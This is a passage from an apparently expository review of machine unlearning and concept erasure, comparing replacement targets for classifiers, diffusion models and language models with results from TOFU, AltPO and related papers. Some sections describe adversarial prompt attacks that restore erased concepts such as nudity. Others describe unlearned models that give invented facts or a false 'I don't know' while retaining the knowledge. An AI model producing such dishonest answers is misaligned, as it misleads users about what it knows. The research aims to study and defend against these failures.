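Wachter and colleagues present their search as a variation on ordinary training in which the input changes and the parameters *w* stay fixed. Replacing a model's unwanted output is ordinary training, because the prompt stays the same and the parameters change until the model gives a new answer.

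Some lessons from counterfactual explanation also apply to choosing a replacement behaviour. A developer who picks the nearest replacement has to choose the scale for measuring distance, even if a formula hides that choice. A replacement that no person or model would plausibly write is a poor candidate even if it scores as near, so it makes sense to look among answers that people or models give. Several replacements may also be safer than one, which is consistent with AltPO's use of several rewrites per question. Training can also satisfy a formula without achieving its purpose, as an adversarial example does. After NPO, for instance, a model's old wording was improbable, but its answers still contained the fact.

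The distance measure is harder to apply to training. In a counterfactual search, *d* measures everything that changes. Training involves two separate distances, one between the old and new answers and one between the old and new models, and a small change in an answer could still require a large change in the parameters. A poor replacement can also do more damage than a poor counterfactual, because training on it changes parameters that the model uses for every other prompt. The lender can discard a poor counterfactual and compute another without changing the model.

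A change in an applicant's circumstances also causes other changes, which an edit to a model may not. An applicant who gets a raise will save more, whether or not the lender's software accounts for it. The small language model that Hase and colleagues edited hardly ever made such related changes, so trainers who want a consistent replacement behaviour may have to work out its consequences and train on those as well.

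## How does the distance of the replacement affect related concepts?

Training a model to answer one question differently also changes its answers to similar questions. A near replacement requires a smaller change, so it may do less damage to related concepts, but it may also leave more of the unwanted behaviour in place. Image models are useful for studying this trade-off because a classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, and software can check what an image generator has drawn.

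### Wrong labels for classifiers

The simplest replacement for a classifier's label is a random wrong one. To make a model forget photographs of cats, developers could label some of them "truck" and others "frog", then fine-tune the model on them. In *Boundary Unlearning*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023) argue that this also randomly shifts the boundaries between the other classes. They retrained a classifier without one class and found that it sorted most of the omitted images into particular classes, not random ones. It placed them near the edges of those classes, where its predictions are uncertain.

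Their method, Boundary Shrink, gives each forgotten image *x* the nearest wrong label. Software finds this label by changing every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the loss:

$$x'=x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x,y,w_0)\big)$$

Here *y* is the correct label, *w*₀ is the original parameters and ε is the size of the change to each pixel. The original model classifies the altered image *x*′, and its prediction becomes the new training label for the unaltered image *x*. The software takes one fairly large step to save time, so the label is only approximately the nearest.

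Chen and colleagues also tried a replacement unlike any existing answer. They added an extra label, trained the model to give it to the forgotten images, and then deleted the label. The table shows the results of removing one class from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

| Model | Accuracy on forgotten images | Accuracy on new images of other classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.9% | 84.8% |
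| Retrained | 0.0% | 85.7% |
| Random labels | 10.4% | 81.8% |
| Nearest wrong label | 5.9% | 83.1% |
| Extra label, later deleted | 9.0% | 81.1% |

Training the model to answer with the nearest wrong label made it forget more than training it with random labels did, and damaged the other classes less. The same was true on photographs of ten celebrities. Training it to answer with the extra label protected the other classes no better than random labels did.

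A model retrained without a class spreads its probability for that class's examples over several other classes, so even the nearest label is a crude target. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025), in *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, shows that an attacker can detect a forgotten class from the probabilities the model gives to similar classes. The paper's remedy divides the forgotten class's probability among the others in proportion to their existing probabilities, then shifts the result towards the most similar classes. In Lewis's terms, this is conditioning followed by a move towards imaging. On CIFAR-10, the remedy reduced the gap to retrained models under this attack by 46 per cent compared with the best earlier method.

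### Training on the nearest misclassified image

People who ask a company to delete their photographs seldom ask it to delete a whole class. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran (2025), in *AMUN*, studied deleting a random tenth of CIFAR-10. A model retrained without those images still labelled 94.5 per cent of them correctly, about the same as for new images. It was just less confident about them than about the images it had trained on. Any wrong label is therefore a poor target for most of the deleted images.

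The AMUN method keeps the correct label for each image to be forgotten and adds a slightly altered copy with a wrong label. It creates the copy by searching for a small change that makes the model misclassify the original. If it finds none within a given distance, it doubles the distance and tries again. The model then trains on both images, and on the retain set if available. Because the two images are almost identical but have different labels, the model becomes less confident about the original.

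The altered image is an adversarial example, which the previous section described as a common failure in searches for the nearest counterfactual. AMUN deliberately trains the model on this image and its wrong label. The model already gives the image that label, so the training contradicts little of what the model has learned.

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues compared methods by their average gap to the retrained model on four measures. Three are accuracies on forgotten, retained and new images, and the fourth is the success rate of an attack designed to distinguish forgotten images from images the model never saw. SalUn, in the table, trains on random labels but changes only the parameters that matter most for the forgotten images.

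| Method | Gap after forgetting 10%, with retain set | Gap after forgetting 50%, with retain set | Gap after forgetting 10%, without retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMUN | 0.62 | 0.33 | 1.94 |
| SalUn | 1.44 | 1.36 | 4.11 |
| Random labels | 1.74 | 1.38 | 4.31 |
| Boundary Shrink | 3.48 | 32.01 | 4.20 |
| Gradient ascent | 4.28 | 4.62 | 68.53 |

The last column overstates how well some of AMUN's rivals performed. Without a retain set, the models trained with SalUn, random labels and Boundary Shrink still correctly labelled every image they were meant to forget. The best settings the researchers found for these methods had evidently changed the models very little, so a model that forgets nothing would have a gap of about 4.

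To find out why AMUN works, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues replaced the altered images and their labels with four substitutes:

- the original image with the adversarial example's wrong label, which is essentially Boundary Shrink
- the original image with some other wrong label
- the adversarial example with some other wrong label
- a random image at the same distance from the original, with the adversarial example's label.

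All four reduced accuracy on new images more than AMUN did, especially without a retain set. The random image has the same label as the adversarial example and is equally close to the original, yet training on it reduced accuracy more. Distance alone therefore doesn't explain AMUN's success. The replacement label also has to be one the model already gives to that image.

A theorem in the same paper nevertheless gives distance a role. If θ_o stands for the original parameters, θ′ for the parameters after one step of AMUN and θ_u for the retrained ones, then

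$$\lVert\theta'-\theta_u\rVert^2\le\lVert\theta_o-\theta_u\rVert^2+\frac{2}{\beta}\,(L\delta-C)$$

Here δ is the distance between the forgotten image and its altered version, *L* limits how fast the model's output can change with its input, and β measures how sharply the loss can curve. *C* combines several losses and is larger when the adversarial example also fools the retrained model. A smaller δ lowers the upper limit on the distance between the unlearned and retrained models, but not necessarily the distance itself. The proof also assumes a convex loss, which deep networks don't have.

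The formula also fits AMUN's results on models built to resist adversarial examples. More than 97 per cent of the altered images were further from their originals than in ordinary models, but AMUN still worked, and the attack did no better than guessing. The outputs of these models change more slowly as the input changes, so *L* is smaller and the same distance matters less.

### Why the damage falls on neighbours

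Average scores can hide serious damage to a few related classes. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, made a classifier of handwritten digits forget the digit 9. With both gradient ascent and random labels, accuracy fell most for the digits whose internal representations were closest to those of 9. They call this *localized collateral forgetting*, and measure it against a model retrained without the deleted data, because deleting data can legitimately change some predictions for neighbouring classes.

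They explain the pattern with linear regression, where a model predicts a number *y* from a list of features *x*. Suppose developers run gradient ascent on one deleted point, *f*, and look at the effect on a retained point, *q*. Let *r* be the model's error on a point and η the step size. Each step changes the two errors as follows:

$$r^{(f)}_{t+1}=\big(1+2\eta\lVert x_f\rVert^2\big)\,r^{(f)}_t,\qquad r^{(q)}_{t+1}=r^{(q)}_t+2\eta\,\langle x_q,x_f\rangle\,r^{(f)}_t$$

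The error on the deleted point grows by a constant factor. The error on the retained point shifts by an amount proportional to ⟨*x_q*, *x_f*⟩, the overlap between the two lists of features. The loss is the square of the error, and in a large dataset the starting errors on the two points are almost unrelated. On average, the shift therefore adds its own square to the loss:

$$\text{extra loss on } q\;\approx\;c\,\sigma^2\,\langle x_q,x_f\rangle^2$$

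σ² is the amount of noise in the data, and *c* depends on the deleted point and the training settings but not on *q*.

For example, suppose all feature vectors have length one and training takes ten steps of size 0.05. The error on the deleted point grows to 2.6 times its original size. For a retained point with an overlap of 0.9, the error shifts by 1.43 times the deleted point's original error, and for one with an overlap of 0.3, it shifts by 0.48 times. The loss squares these shifts, so the first retained point's extra loss is nine times the second's. A point with an overlap of −0.9 gains as much loss as one with 0.9, so in this model a point is at risk if it lies along the same line as the deleted point, even in the opposite direction.

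Random labels cause damage in a similar way. With two classes, drawing a new random label at every step has the same average effect as training the model towards a probability of one half, whereas a model retrained without the deleted image might give it a probability of 0.9 for one class. Dolgova and Stich call this disagreement *target mismatch*. The mismatch carries over to other images, and it affects them more when more of their representation lies in the directions that the forgotten examples span.

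Training on the retain set at the same time repairs only part of the damage. Dolgova and Stich analysed a linear classifier with at least as many features as examples. They proved that long training on the whole retain set, with almost no pull of the parameters towards zero, restores agreement with the retrained model on every retained training image. The two models can still score a new image differently. Its features may be partly a combination of retained images and partly a combination of forgotten ones, and the unlearned model loses whatever the forgotten part contributed to the score. If the retrained model gives the new image a score of 2.0, of which 0.5 comes from the forgotten part, the unlearned model gives it 1.5. A developer who tests only on retained training images would miss this difference.

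### Labels from a local teacher

If target mismatch causes the damage, developers should look for better targets for the forgotten images instead of relying on the retain set. The ideal target is what a retrained model would predict. Local Teacher Distillation, the method that Dolgova and Stich propose, approximates it in four steps:

1. Use the original model's internal representations to find the retained images most similar to the forgotten ones.
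2. Train a small "teacher" network on those images with their correct labels.
3. Use the teacher to predict probabilities for the forgotten images, keep the three highest for each, and rescale them to sum to one.
4. Fine-tune the original model on the retain set and on the forgotten images with these probabilities as labels.

They tested it on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, by deleting half of the training images of couches. The retrained model could still recognise couches because it was trained on the other half. The table shows accuracy averaged over five runs.

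| Model | Remaining couch images | Deleted couch images | New couch images | All new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 99.7% | 47.4% | 49.6% | 72.1% |
| Gradient ascent | 66.6% | 68.6% | 31.0% | 69.6% |
| Random labels | 88.2% | 73.2% | 50.2% | 67.9% |
| AMUN | 87.0% | 67.4% | 54.4% | 72.6% |
| Local Teacher Distillation | 97.4% | 53.4% | 43.0% | 70.8% |

Gradient ascent is 18.6 points below the retrained model on new images of couches but only 2.5 points below in the last column, so the last column alone understates the damage. Local Teacher Distillation had the smallest average gap on couch images, at 4.9 points, compared with 12.4 for AMUN, the next best. On new couch images, however, random labels and AMUN were both closer to the retrained model. Local Teacher Distillation took about four minutes, whereas retraining took 26.

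Dolgova and Stich then varied which retained images the teacher learned from, which is a direct test of distance.

| Images used to train the teacher | Unlearned model's accuracy on deleted couch images | Unlearned model's accuracy on new couch images |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest | 53.4% | 43.0% |
| Random | 20.0% | 37.6% |
| Farthest | 15.9% | 37.8% |
| None (retrained model) | 47.4% | 49.6% |

Training the teacher on the nearest images gave by far the best match to the retrained model on the deleted couches. This may be partly because the nearest images presumably included many of the remaining couches, while a random selection from 100 classes would include few. The teacher trained on random images labelled only 0.3 per cent of the deleted couches correctly, so it had hardly learned the label "couch". The experiment shows that the teacher needs relevant examples, but it doesn't separate the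 effect of similarity from the effect of having seen the class.

The retrained model still labelled nearly half of the deleted couches as couches. When the aim is to delete data, the right replacement is often the old answer with less confidence. Developers who want to erase a concept instead want the model to stop producing it altogether.

### Redirecting a concept in an image generator

A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and repeatedly predicting which part of the picture is noise, so that software can remove some of it. The prompt influences each prediction. Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, write the usual objective for erasing a concept as

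$$\min_{\theta'}\;\lVert\epsilon_{\theta'}(c_e)-\epsilon_{\theta}(c_t)\rVert^2+\lVert\epsilon_{\theta'}(c_n)-\epsilon_{\theta}(c_n)\rVert^2$$

where ε is the predicted noise, θ stands for the original parameters and θ′ for the edited ones. The first term redirects the erased concept, *c_e*, to the anchor, *c_t*, and the second preserves a neutral concept, *c_n*. Many methods use the same anchor for everything, such as "a photo" or an empty prompt.

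Bui and colleagues tested this practice on 25 concepts in five groups: dog breeds, vehicles, musical instruments, buildings and equipment. They generated 500 images of each concept before and after an erasure, and counted how often the requested concept was among an image classifier's top five predictions.

The first anchor was the empty prompt. After "English springer" was erased, the classifier found no English springers, and it also recognised other dog breeds much less often. Most concepts in other groups hardly changed. The exceptions were oboes and bell cotes (small structures that hold church bells), which the original model had drawn recognisably only about 60 per cent of the time. These got worse whichever concept was erased. Erasing one concept could also harm a second more than erasing the second harmed the first.

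Next, they erased one concept from each group with seven different anchors: a synonym, two related concepts, a broader category, two unrelated concepts and the empty prompt. The synonym did the least damage to other concepts but was also the least effective at erasing. In all five groups, a closely related concept did the next least damage, such as "Clumber spaniel" for "English springer" or "moving van" for "garbage truck". The unrelated concepts did about as much damage as the empty prompt. Whatever the anchor, the damage stayed mostly within the erased concept's group.

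Picking such anchors by hand would be slow, so Bui and colleagues built Adaptive Guided Erasure (AGE). At each stage of training, it searches for the anchor that maximises a combined loss, then adjusts the model to make that loss small. One part of the loss is large when the anchor looks unlike the erased concept, which rules out synonyms. The other part is large when training has disturbed the anchor, which favours close neighbours, since training disturbs them most.

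One test erased five of ten easily recognised object classes at a time. The table shows how often the classifier's top five guesses left out an erased class or included a class the model was meant to keep.

| Method | Erased classes not recognised | Other classes recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.4% | 97.6% |
| UCE, with a fixed anchor | 100% | 49.5% |
| AP, the best earlier method at preserving other classes | 96.1% | 79.9% |
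| AGE | 95.7% | 95.6% |

AGE erased slightly less than the other two methods but preserved far more. The anchor's distance can't be the only reason it preserved more, because AGE also trains the model to keep each anchor unchanged, which directly protects the erased concept's neighbours.

### Sibling concepts

*SELECT* reports a more controlled comparison, in which researchers erased ten concepts and changed nothing but the anchor. For "cat", the five kinds of anchor were:

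- overlapping with the target: "kitten" and "house cat"
- visually similar: "tiger" and "lynx"
- generic: "animal" and the empty prompt
- sibling: six other animals, including "raccoon" and "rabbit"
- unrelated: "chair" and "airplane".

The researchers measured how far the model's response to the erased concept fell, as a share of its original level, and measured damage to other concepts the same way.

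| Kind of anchor | Suppression of the erased concept | Damage to close neighbours | Damage to a broad set of concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping | 4.2% | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| Visually similar | 10.1% | 2.0% | 1.3% |
| Generic | 12.9% | 2.6% | 1.5% |
| Sibling | 15.5% | 2.3% | 1.3% |
| Unrelated | 25.3% | 4.5% | 2.5% |

Small percentages here can reflect large visible changes. In a later test, a score for how well images matched the prompt "cat" fell by only 24 per cent, but the share of images that a classifier recognised as cats fell from 100 per cent to zero.

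The researchers recommend *sibling exclusive* anchors, which belong to the same broader category as the erased concept and are about as specific, but can't have the attributes that define it. For example, "poodle" can replace "corgi", but "Welsh corgi" and "dog" can't. For nudity, the method keeps the person and replaces the nakedness, using anchors such as "a gardener in overalls and long sleeves".

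To choose among siblings, the SELECT method uses a language model to generate candidates. It discards those that strongly evoke words associated with the erased concept, because such words can bring the concept back. For instance, after a developer erases "blood", a prompt containing "red", "wound" and "stain" may still produce something like bloodstains. From the remaining candidates, it picks the one that fits most naturally into prompts written for the erased concept. It adds other good candidates to the list of concepts that training must preserve.

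On nine objects, this combination did much better than fixed anchors. With "ground" as the anchor, a classifier still recognised the erased object in 36 per cent of images on average, compared with 0.5 per cent for SELECT. It recognised close neighbours in 92 per cent of images with "ground" and 93 per cent with SELECT. But the fixed anchors were tested with a list of random concepts to preserve, while SELECT's list contained close neighbours, so the test can't show how much the anchor itself helped to protect those neighbours.

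The celebrity experiment is fairer because every method used the same list of people to preserve. The table shows how often a face detector recognised the celebrities when the researchers combined each anchor with two existing erasure algorithms, SPEED and MACE.

| Algorithm and anchor | Erased celebrities recognised | Other celebrities recognised |
|---|---|---|
| SPEED, "a person" | 24.2% | 89.3% |
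| SPEED, sibling | 12.7% | 88.7% |
| MACE, "a person" | 2.5% | 79.0% |
| MACE, sibling | 1.6% | 76.9% |

Here sibling anchors improved erasure but slightly reduced preservation. Erasing nudity with SPEED also involved a trade-off. Software detected 15 exposed body parts with the gardener anchors, 75 with "a person wearing clothes" as the anchor, and 647 with the original model. But on ordinary prompts, the gardener anchors led to lower image quality than "a person wearing clothes", and the images matched their prompts less well.

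### When someone tries to bring the concept back

Tests with ordinary prompts give little evidence of whether an erasure withstands deliberate attempts to get around it. An attacker can use software to search for odd strings of words that make an edited model produce the erased concept again. *AEGIS* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that choosing an anchor mainly to protect other concepts leaves a model open to such attacks.

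They argue that training on a single word doesn't cover the whole concept. In the original model, the noise predictions for "nudity" and "naked" are close together, while those for "sexual" and "erotic" are further away. Erasing "nudity" with ESD, a standard method, hardly changed the predictions for the more distant words, and attackers could still exploit those words.

AEGIS therefore adjusts an artificial prompt, *c*′, until it lies near the centre of this group of meanings. Training then makes the model respond to the erased word with

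$$\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z)-\eta\,\big(\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z\mid c')-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z)\big)$$

where *z* is the partly noisy image, θ₀ stands for the original parameters and η sets the strength. The first term is the model's prediction without any prompt. The rest moves this prediction *away* from the centre of the unwanted concept. AGE and SELECT look for a near alternative to draw instead, but AEGIS uses a near point to work out which direction to avoid.

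When Li and colleagues added only this artificial prompt to ESD, one attack's success rate fell from 76 to 26 per cent. The full AEGIS method also trains against adversarial prompts and limits changes to the parameters. The table compares AEGIS with AGE when both are used to erase nudity. FID measures how much a set of generated images differs from a set of real ones, so lower is better.

| Model | Success of P4D attack | Success of UnlearnDiffAtk attack | Success of Ring-A-Bell attack | FID |
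|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 100% | 83% | 16.7 |
| AGE | 89% | 90% | 80% | 16.8 |
| AEGIS | 12% | 8% | 4% | 17.4 |

AGE preserved image quality almost perfectly but gave very little protection against attack. AEGIS gave much more protection but slightly reduced image quality. But FID is an average over many ordinary images, so it could miss localised damage of the kind Dolgova and Stich found. Which anchor an artist or developer prefers will depend on whether they expect users to try to restore the concept.

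### Is the rule a finding?

The studies of AGE and SELECT both recommend an anchor that is near the erased concept but lacks its defining attribute. Part of this advice follows from the definition of erasure. If the original model draws the same thing for the anchor as for the erased concept, as it would for a perfect synonym, the first term of the objective is zero before training starts, and the model learns nothing.

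The claim that close replacements protect other concepts could have turned out false, so the evidence for it is more informative. Bui and colleagues found the same pattern in all five of their groups. Their close anchors were among the 25 concepts they scored, which may have slightly improved the results for those anchors, since training towards "Clumber spaniel" is unlikely to make the model forget Clumber spaniels.

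In SELECT's comparison of five kinds of anchor, the preference for siblings depends on the score. Siblings came first on neither suppression nor damage. They won on a combined score that the researchers designed:

$$\text{score}=\min\!\Big(\frac{S}{\tau},\,1\Big)\,(1-D)$$

*S* is suppression, *D* is damage and τ is the threshold for sufficient erasure. Suppression beyond the threshold does not raise the score. The next table applies this formula to the average results above at three thresholds, using damage to close neighbours as *D*. The researchers set a threshold for each concept and combined several kinds of damage, so the table illustrates the formula and does not reproduce their scores.

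| Kind of anchor | Score with threshold 10% | Score with threshold 15% | Score with threshold 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping | 0.417 | 0.278 | 0.167 |
| Visually similar | **0.980** | 0.659 | 0.395 |
| Generic | 0.974 | 0.839 | 0.504 |
| Sibling | 0.977 | **0.977** | 0.607 |
| Unrelated | 0.955 | 0.955 | **0.955** |

The best anchor depends on the threshold, and siblings are best only for thresholds between about 10 and 16 per cent. A developer who needs stronger suppression would choose an unrelated anchor and accept about twice the damage to neighbouring concepts.

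Two results don't depend on the threshold. Compared with generic anchors, the usual choice, siblings suppressed the erased concept more and did less damage to its neighbours. Siblings also did the least damage relative to suppression, at 15 per cent, compared with 18 per cent for unrelated anchors, about 20 per cent for generic and visually similar ones, and 33 per cent for overlapping ones.

These ratios are a fair comparison only if damage grows in proportion to suppression, which nobody has checked here. Every anchor had the same training settings, so the weaker ones might have matched the suppression of the stronger ones with longer training, though how much this would have damaged related concepts is unknown. A better experiment would train with each anchor until suppression reached the same level, both under attack and on ordinary prompts, and then compare the damage.

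## Should a forgotten fact be replaced by "I don't know" or by another answer?

When an image generator is trained to forget a concept, a good replacement is often a closely related one, such as a poodle for a corgi. For a fact, the closest replacement is another statement of the same kind, which is usually false. For example, a model trained to stop saying that an invented author writes true crime could say "She writes detective fiction" instead, which would be untrue. It could also say "I don't know", but that is much further from the old answer and is true only if the model has really lost the fact. Researchers have built methods around both replacements, and they disagree partly because they want different things from unlearning.

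### Generic answers for Harry Potter

In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) tried to make Llama 2 forget the Harry Potter books. They rejected gradient ascent because most words in the books have nothing to do with Harry Potter. Suppressing "Harry" after "Hello. My name is" would mainly damage the model's use of that ordinary phrase. Suppressing "Ron" as the name of Harry's best friend would make "Hermione" the most likely answer, much as the squeezing effect predicts.

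They wanted to replace each word with the one that a model without the books would have predicted. To estimate it, they trained a copy of the model further on the books. Words whose scores rose in the copy are probably specific to the books, so they subtracted a multiple of the rise:

$$v_{\text{generic}}=v_{\text{baseline}}-\alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(v_{\text{reinforced}}-v_{\text{baseline}}\big)$$

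Each *v* is a list of scores, one for every possible next token. "Baseline" refers to the original model and "reinforced" to the copy. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so a token that scores lower in the copy keeps its original score. α sets the strength of the subtraction. The table applies the formula to made-up scores for the word after "Harry saw his best friends," with α at 5, the value used in the paper.

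| Next word | Original model | Copy with more training | Generic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ron" | 8.0 | 9.0 | 3.0 |
| "Hermione" | 7.5 | 8.5 | 2.5 |
| "Sarah" | 4.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 |

"Sarah" now has the highest score and becomes the replacement. The calculation fails if the extra training only changes which friend scores highest. If the copy's score for "Ron" were 7.9, there would be no rise to subtract, and "Ron" would keep the highest score at 8.0. The calculation also fails when the prompt names a main character, because the original model is so confident that more training hardly changes its scores.

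Eldan and Russinovich therefore had GPT-4 build a dictionary of about 1,500 expressions specific to the books, each with a generic replacement, such as "Skyball" for "Quidditch" and "Jon" for "Harry". They ran the original model on the translated text, applied the subtraction to its predictions, and trained the model to continue the untranslated text with the resulting words. After 120 training steps, a score for familiarity with the books had fallen from 0.290 to 0.007, and accuracy on seven common benchmarks had dropped by less than three percentage points. When asked who Harry Potter is, the model answered that he is a British actor, writer and director.

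The translated names caused inconsistencies. A passage in which Harry introduces himself would train the model to write that Harry said "my name is Jon". Eldan and Russinovich reduced this by leaving repeated names out of the loss and lowering the scores of translated names that had already appeared. Some knowledge also survived, and the model still listed Hogwarts among famous fictional schools. Eldan and Russinovich warn that the method may remove too much, such as what the model learned from encyclopaedia articles about the books. The method may work less well on non-fiction, which has fewer distinctive names.

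Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter*, wanted a model that forgets a person without writing gibberish or inventing facts about them. Their example is the German historian Wilhelm Wattenbach, who was born in Rantzau. They imagine many parallel universes in which Wattenbach has a different life, and average the model's predictions over all of them:

$$p\big(Y\mid do(X=x)\big)=\sum_{e}p(Y\mid X=x,E=e)\,p(E=e)$$

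*X* is the text so far, *Y* is the next token, and *e* is one possible set of facts about Wattenbach. The *do* means that the text is fixed from outside, so it is not evidence about which set of facts is true. In practice, the researchers replace Wattenbach's name with another person's, prompt the original model to answer from its stored information about that person, and change the name back in the output. They repeat this with several people and train the model on the average. This method spreads the probability over many possible worlds instead of looking for the closest one, as Lewis's account does, so no single false birthplace becomes very likely.

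Liu and colleagues report that the model invented less when they averaged over several names than when they used one. They could also adjust the method to bring the model closer to either the retrained model or their own criteria, so these are different goals.

### How TOFU scores a forgotten fact

Harry Potter is an awkward test case because he appears throughout the training data. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) designed *TOFU* around a different case, a private person who appears in a single article and asks to be forgotten. They used GPT-4 to write 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. They assigned each author attributes such as birthplace, genre and parents' jobs, because an early version without them had too little variety, with most authors born in the 1970s. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) describes the benchmark as the de facto testbed for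 unlearning in language models, so TOFU's scoring rules have shaped the debate about replacements.

TOFU has two main scores. *Model utility* measures what the model can still do on three sets of questions at increasing distances from the forget set: the other invented authors, real authors, and general facts about the world. *Forget quality* measures resemblance to the retrained model. It starts from a truth ratio for each question *q* in the forget set:

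$$R=\frac{\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{\hat a\in A}p(\hat a\mid q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{p(\tilde a\mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

The numerator is the average probability of the five wrong answers in the set *A*, and the denominator is the probability of *ã*, a paraphrase of the true answer. The exponents adjust for answer length. If the wrong answers average 0.2 and the paraphrase has 0.8, *R* is 0.25 and the model clearly favours the true answer. If both are 0.4, *R* is 1 and the model favours neither.

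A statistical test then compares the unlearned model's ratios with the retrained model's. Forget quality is the test's p-value, which is 1 when the two sets of ratios match perfectly. Some papers report its logarithm, so their best score is zero. Zhang and colleagues treat a p-value above 0.05 as evidence of meaningful forgetting. This is a lenient standard, because a high p-value means only that the test found no clear difference, and differences are harder to detect in a small forget set. TOFU's forget sets range from 40 to 400 questions.

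Neither score depends on what the model writes when someone asks about a forgotten author, so a model could do well on both and still answer in gibberish.

### Several false answers against one refusal

Mekala and colleagues found that this happened, and added a score for which GPT-4o mini judged whether each answer to a forget-set question was coherent and consistent with the question. A clear refusal counted as a sensible answer, so the score didn't favour invented facts over "I don't know".

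AltPO has the model rewrite each answer five times with different facts, and adds the ordinary training loss on the retain set. For example, one original answer gave an author's father as a civil engineer and her mother as unemployed. Two of the rewrites made the parents a florist and a chef, and a dentist and a financial adviser. After training, the model answered that her father was an actor and her mother a military officer. This matches none of the five rewrites printed in the paper, so the model had apparently learned to guess rather than repeat a particular falsehood.

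The table shows results for Llama 2 after unlearning 10 per cent of the authors. NPO makes the old answer less likely without supplying a new one.

| Training | Forget quality | Model utility | Sensible answers to forget-set questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 1.00 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| NPO | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| DPO towards "I don't know" | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| AltPO | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.86 |

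All three methods pass the 0.05 threshold, but four out of five of NPO's answers made no sense or contradicted the question. AltPO lost points mainly because it sometimes altered an author's name. The model trained towards "I don't know" lost points because it often failed to refuse properly, and in one case its whole answer was "hh alloof. hopefully."

Such failures fit Mekala and colleagues' objection that a stock reply requires larger changes to the parameters. Training may need to change the probabilities of only a few tokens to produce a rewritten answer, because it shares most of its words with the original, whereas "I don't know" differs from the first word. Their evidence for this explanation is indirect but fairly consistent. When the forget set was only 1 per cent of the authors, every answer from the "I don't know" model was sensible, compared with 83 per cent for AltPO, but the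 "I don't know" model's utility fell from 0.62 to 0.52, while AltPO's stayed at 0.62.

The comparison also depends on how carefully researchers tune each method. Mekala and colleagues searched for the best settings for every method. In another paper, discussed below, training the same model to answer "I don't know" with the same retain loss reduced model utility to zero on the same 10 per cent task. Training a stock refusal is evidently easy to get wrong, but a bad result with one set of settings doesn't show that it must fail.

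In another AltPO experiment, Mekala and colleagues trained the model on the false answers without also pushing against the true one, and forget quality was below 10⁻¹¹. The model had learned the false answers but still ranked the true answer much as it had before. They also varied the number of false answers per question. Forget quality was 0.06 with one false answer, 0.74 with five and 0.25 with ten. The model's confidence, measured as the average probability it gave its own answers, fell from 0.87 to 0.78 to 0.65.

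Mekala and colleagues propose to prevent misinformation by having other software detect and block a model's guesses, which is easier when the model is less confident in them. They leave open whether an unlearned model should admit ignorance or guess as a retrained model might.

### The case for honesty

*Unlearners Can Lie* rejects invented answers, arguing that they mislead users more than an admission of uncertainty does. It defines an honest unlearned model as one that has lost the target knowledge, consistently acknowledges this, and remains useful and honest on other subjects. One example concerns Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker withdrew because of heart risks. After unlearning with RMU, which pushes a model's activations towards a random vector, a model made up a description of the drug. A user could act on such an answer but would probably ignore gibberish.

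The researchers tested nine methods on the biology questions in WMDP. None of these methods trains a model to give invented facts, so the experiments don't test the researchers' objection to such training. Their argument is strong for medical questions but weaker for details about a fictional wizard.

Their experiments are a stronger argument against "I don't know". They fine-tuned a model to give that answer to questions from the forget set, and it often did. But when they asked for the same information in multiple-choice questions, its accuracy was still high. The model still had the knowledge, so its "I don't know" was false.

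They also checked whether refusals last by asking a mild follow-up after each refusal and counting how often the model refused again. The table shows both refusal rates as shares of all questions. BLUR is another method that randomises activations, and ReVa is the researchers' own method.

| Training | Refused the first question | Refused both times |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| RMU | 1.4% | 0.2% |
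| RMU, then fine-tuning on "I don't know" | 63.4% | 26.2% |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.9% | 45.4% |
| BLUR, then ReVa | 64.3% | 63.0% |

When applied after RMU, fine-tuning on "I don't know" made the model refuse slightly more often than ReVa did the first time it was asked, but the model abandoned nearly 60 per cent of those refusals when the researchers asked again. With ReVa, the model abandoned about a quarter of its refusals when the method was applied after RMU and 2 per cent when it was applied after BLUR.

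ReVa trains a model towards an internal state instead of a fixed sentence. The researchers extracted a direction associated with refusing from an RMU-trained model's activations on 20 prompts it had refused. They then trained the model to move its activations on forget-set text towards that direction, whereas RMU uses a random one. This took about six minutes on two graphics processors, compared with three and a half hours for a method that fine-tunes on refusals. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning on a fixed sentence links it to particular words in the question, so the refusal disappears when the wording changes.

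ReVa did not work in every format. When the researchers added "I don't know" as a fifth option in the multiple-choice test, the model trained with RMU and ReVa chose it only 7 per cent of the time, slightly less often than the model trained with RMU alone. Models trained by gradient ascent chose the fifth option very often because they had learned to avoid the first four positions. They chose it about as often when it read "I like the weather in California", and at roughly the rate expected by chance when the researchers shuffled the options.

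### Is the fact gone or only covered?

In *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025) distinguish removing a fact from hiding it among distractions. They count a fact as removed when the model is about as uncertain of the answer as a model that never saw the fact. They measure uncertainty by entropy, which is zero when one answer is certain and highest when all are equally likely. Training on a few false answers moves probability to those answers, so the model stays more certain than it should be. It may also give the true answer when a question rules out the false ones.

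They tested this by making Llama 3.1 forget ten real people, two at a time, with a version of the averaging method from Liu and colleagues. The model still invented details, such as that the Italian writer Benedetto Varchi was born in New York, and refused only 9 per cent of open questions. On five-option multiple-choice questions, it chose the true answer 37 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for the original model and 20 per cent for guessing. Much of the knowledge, but not all of it, had become inaccessible.

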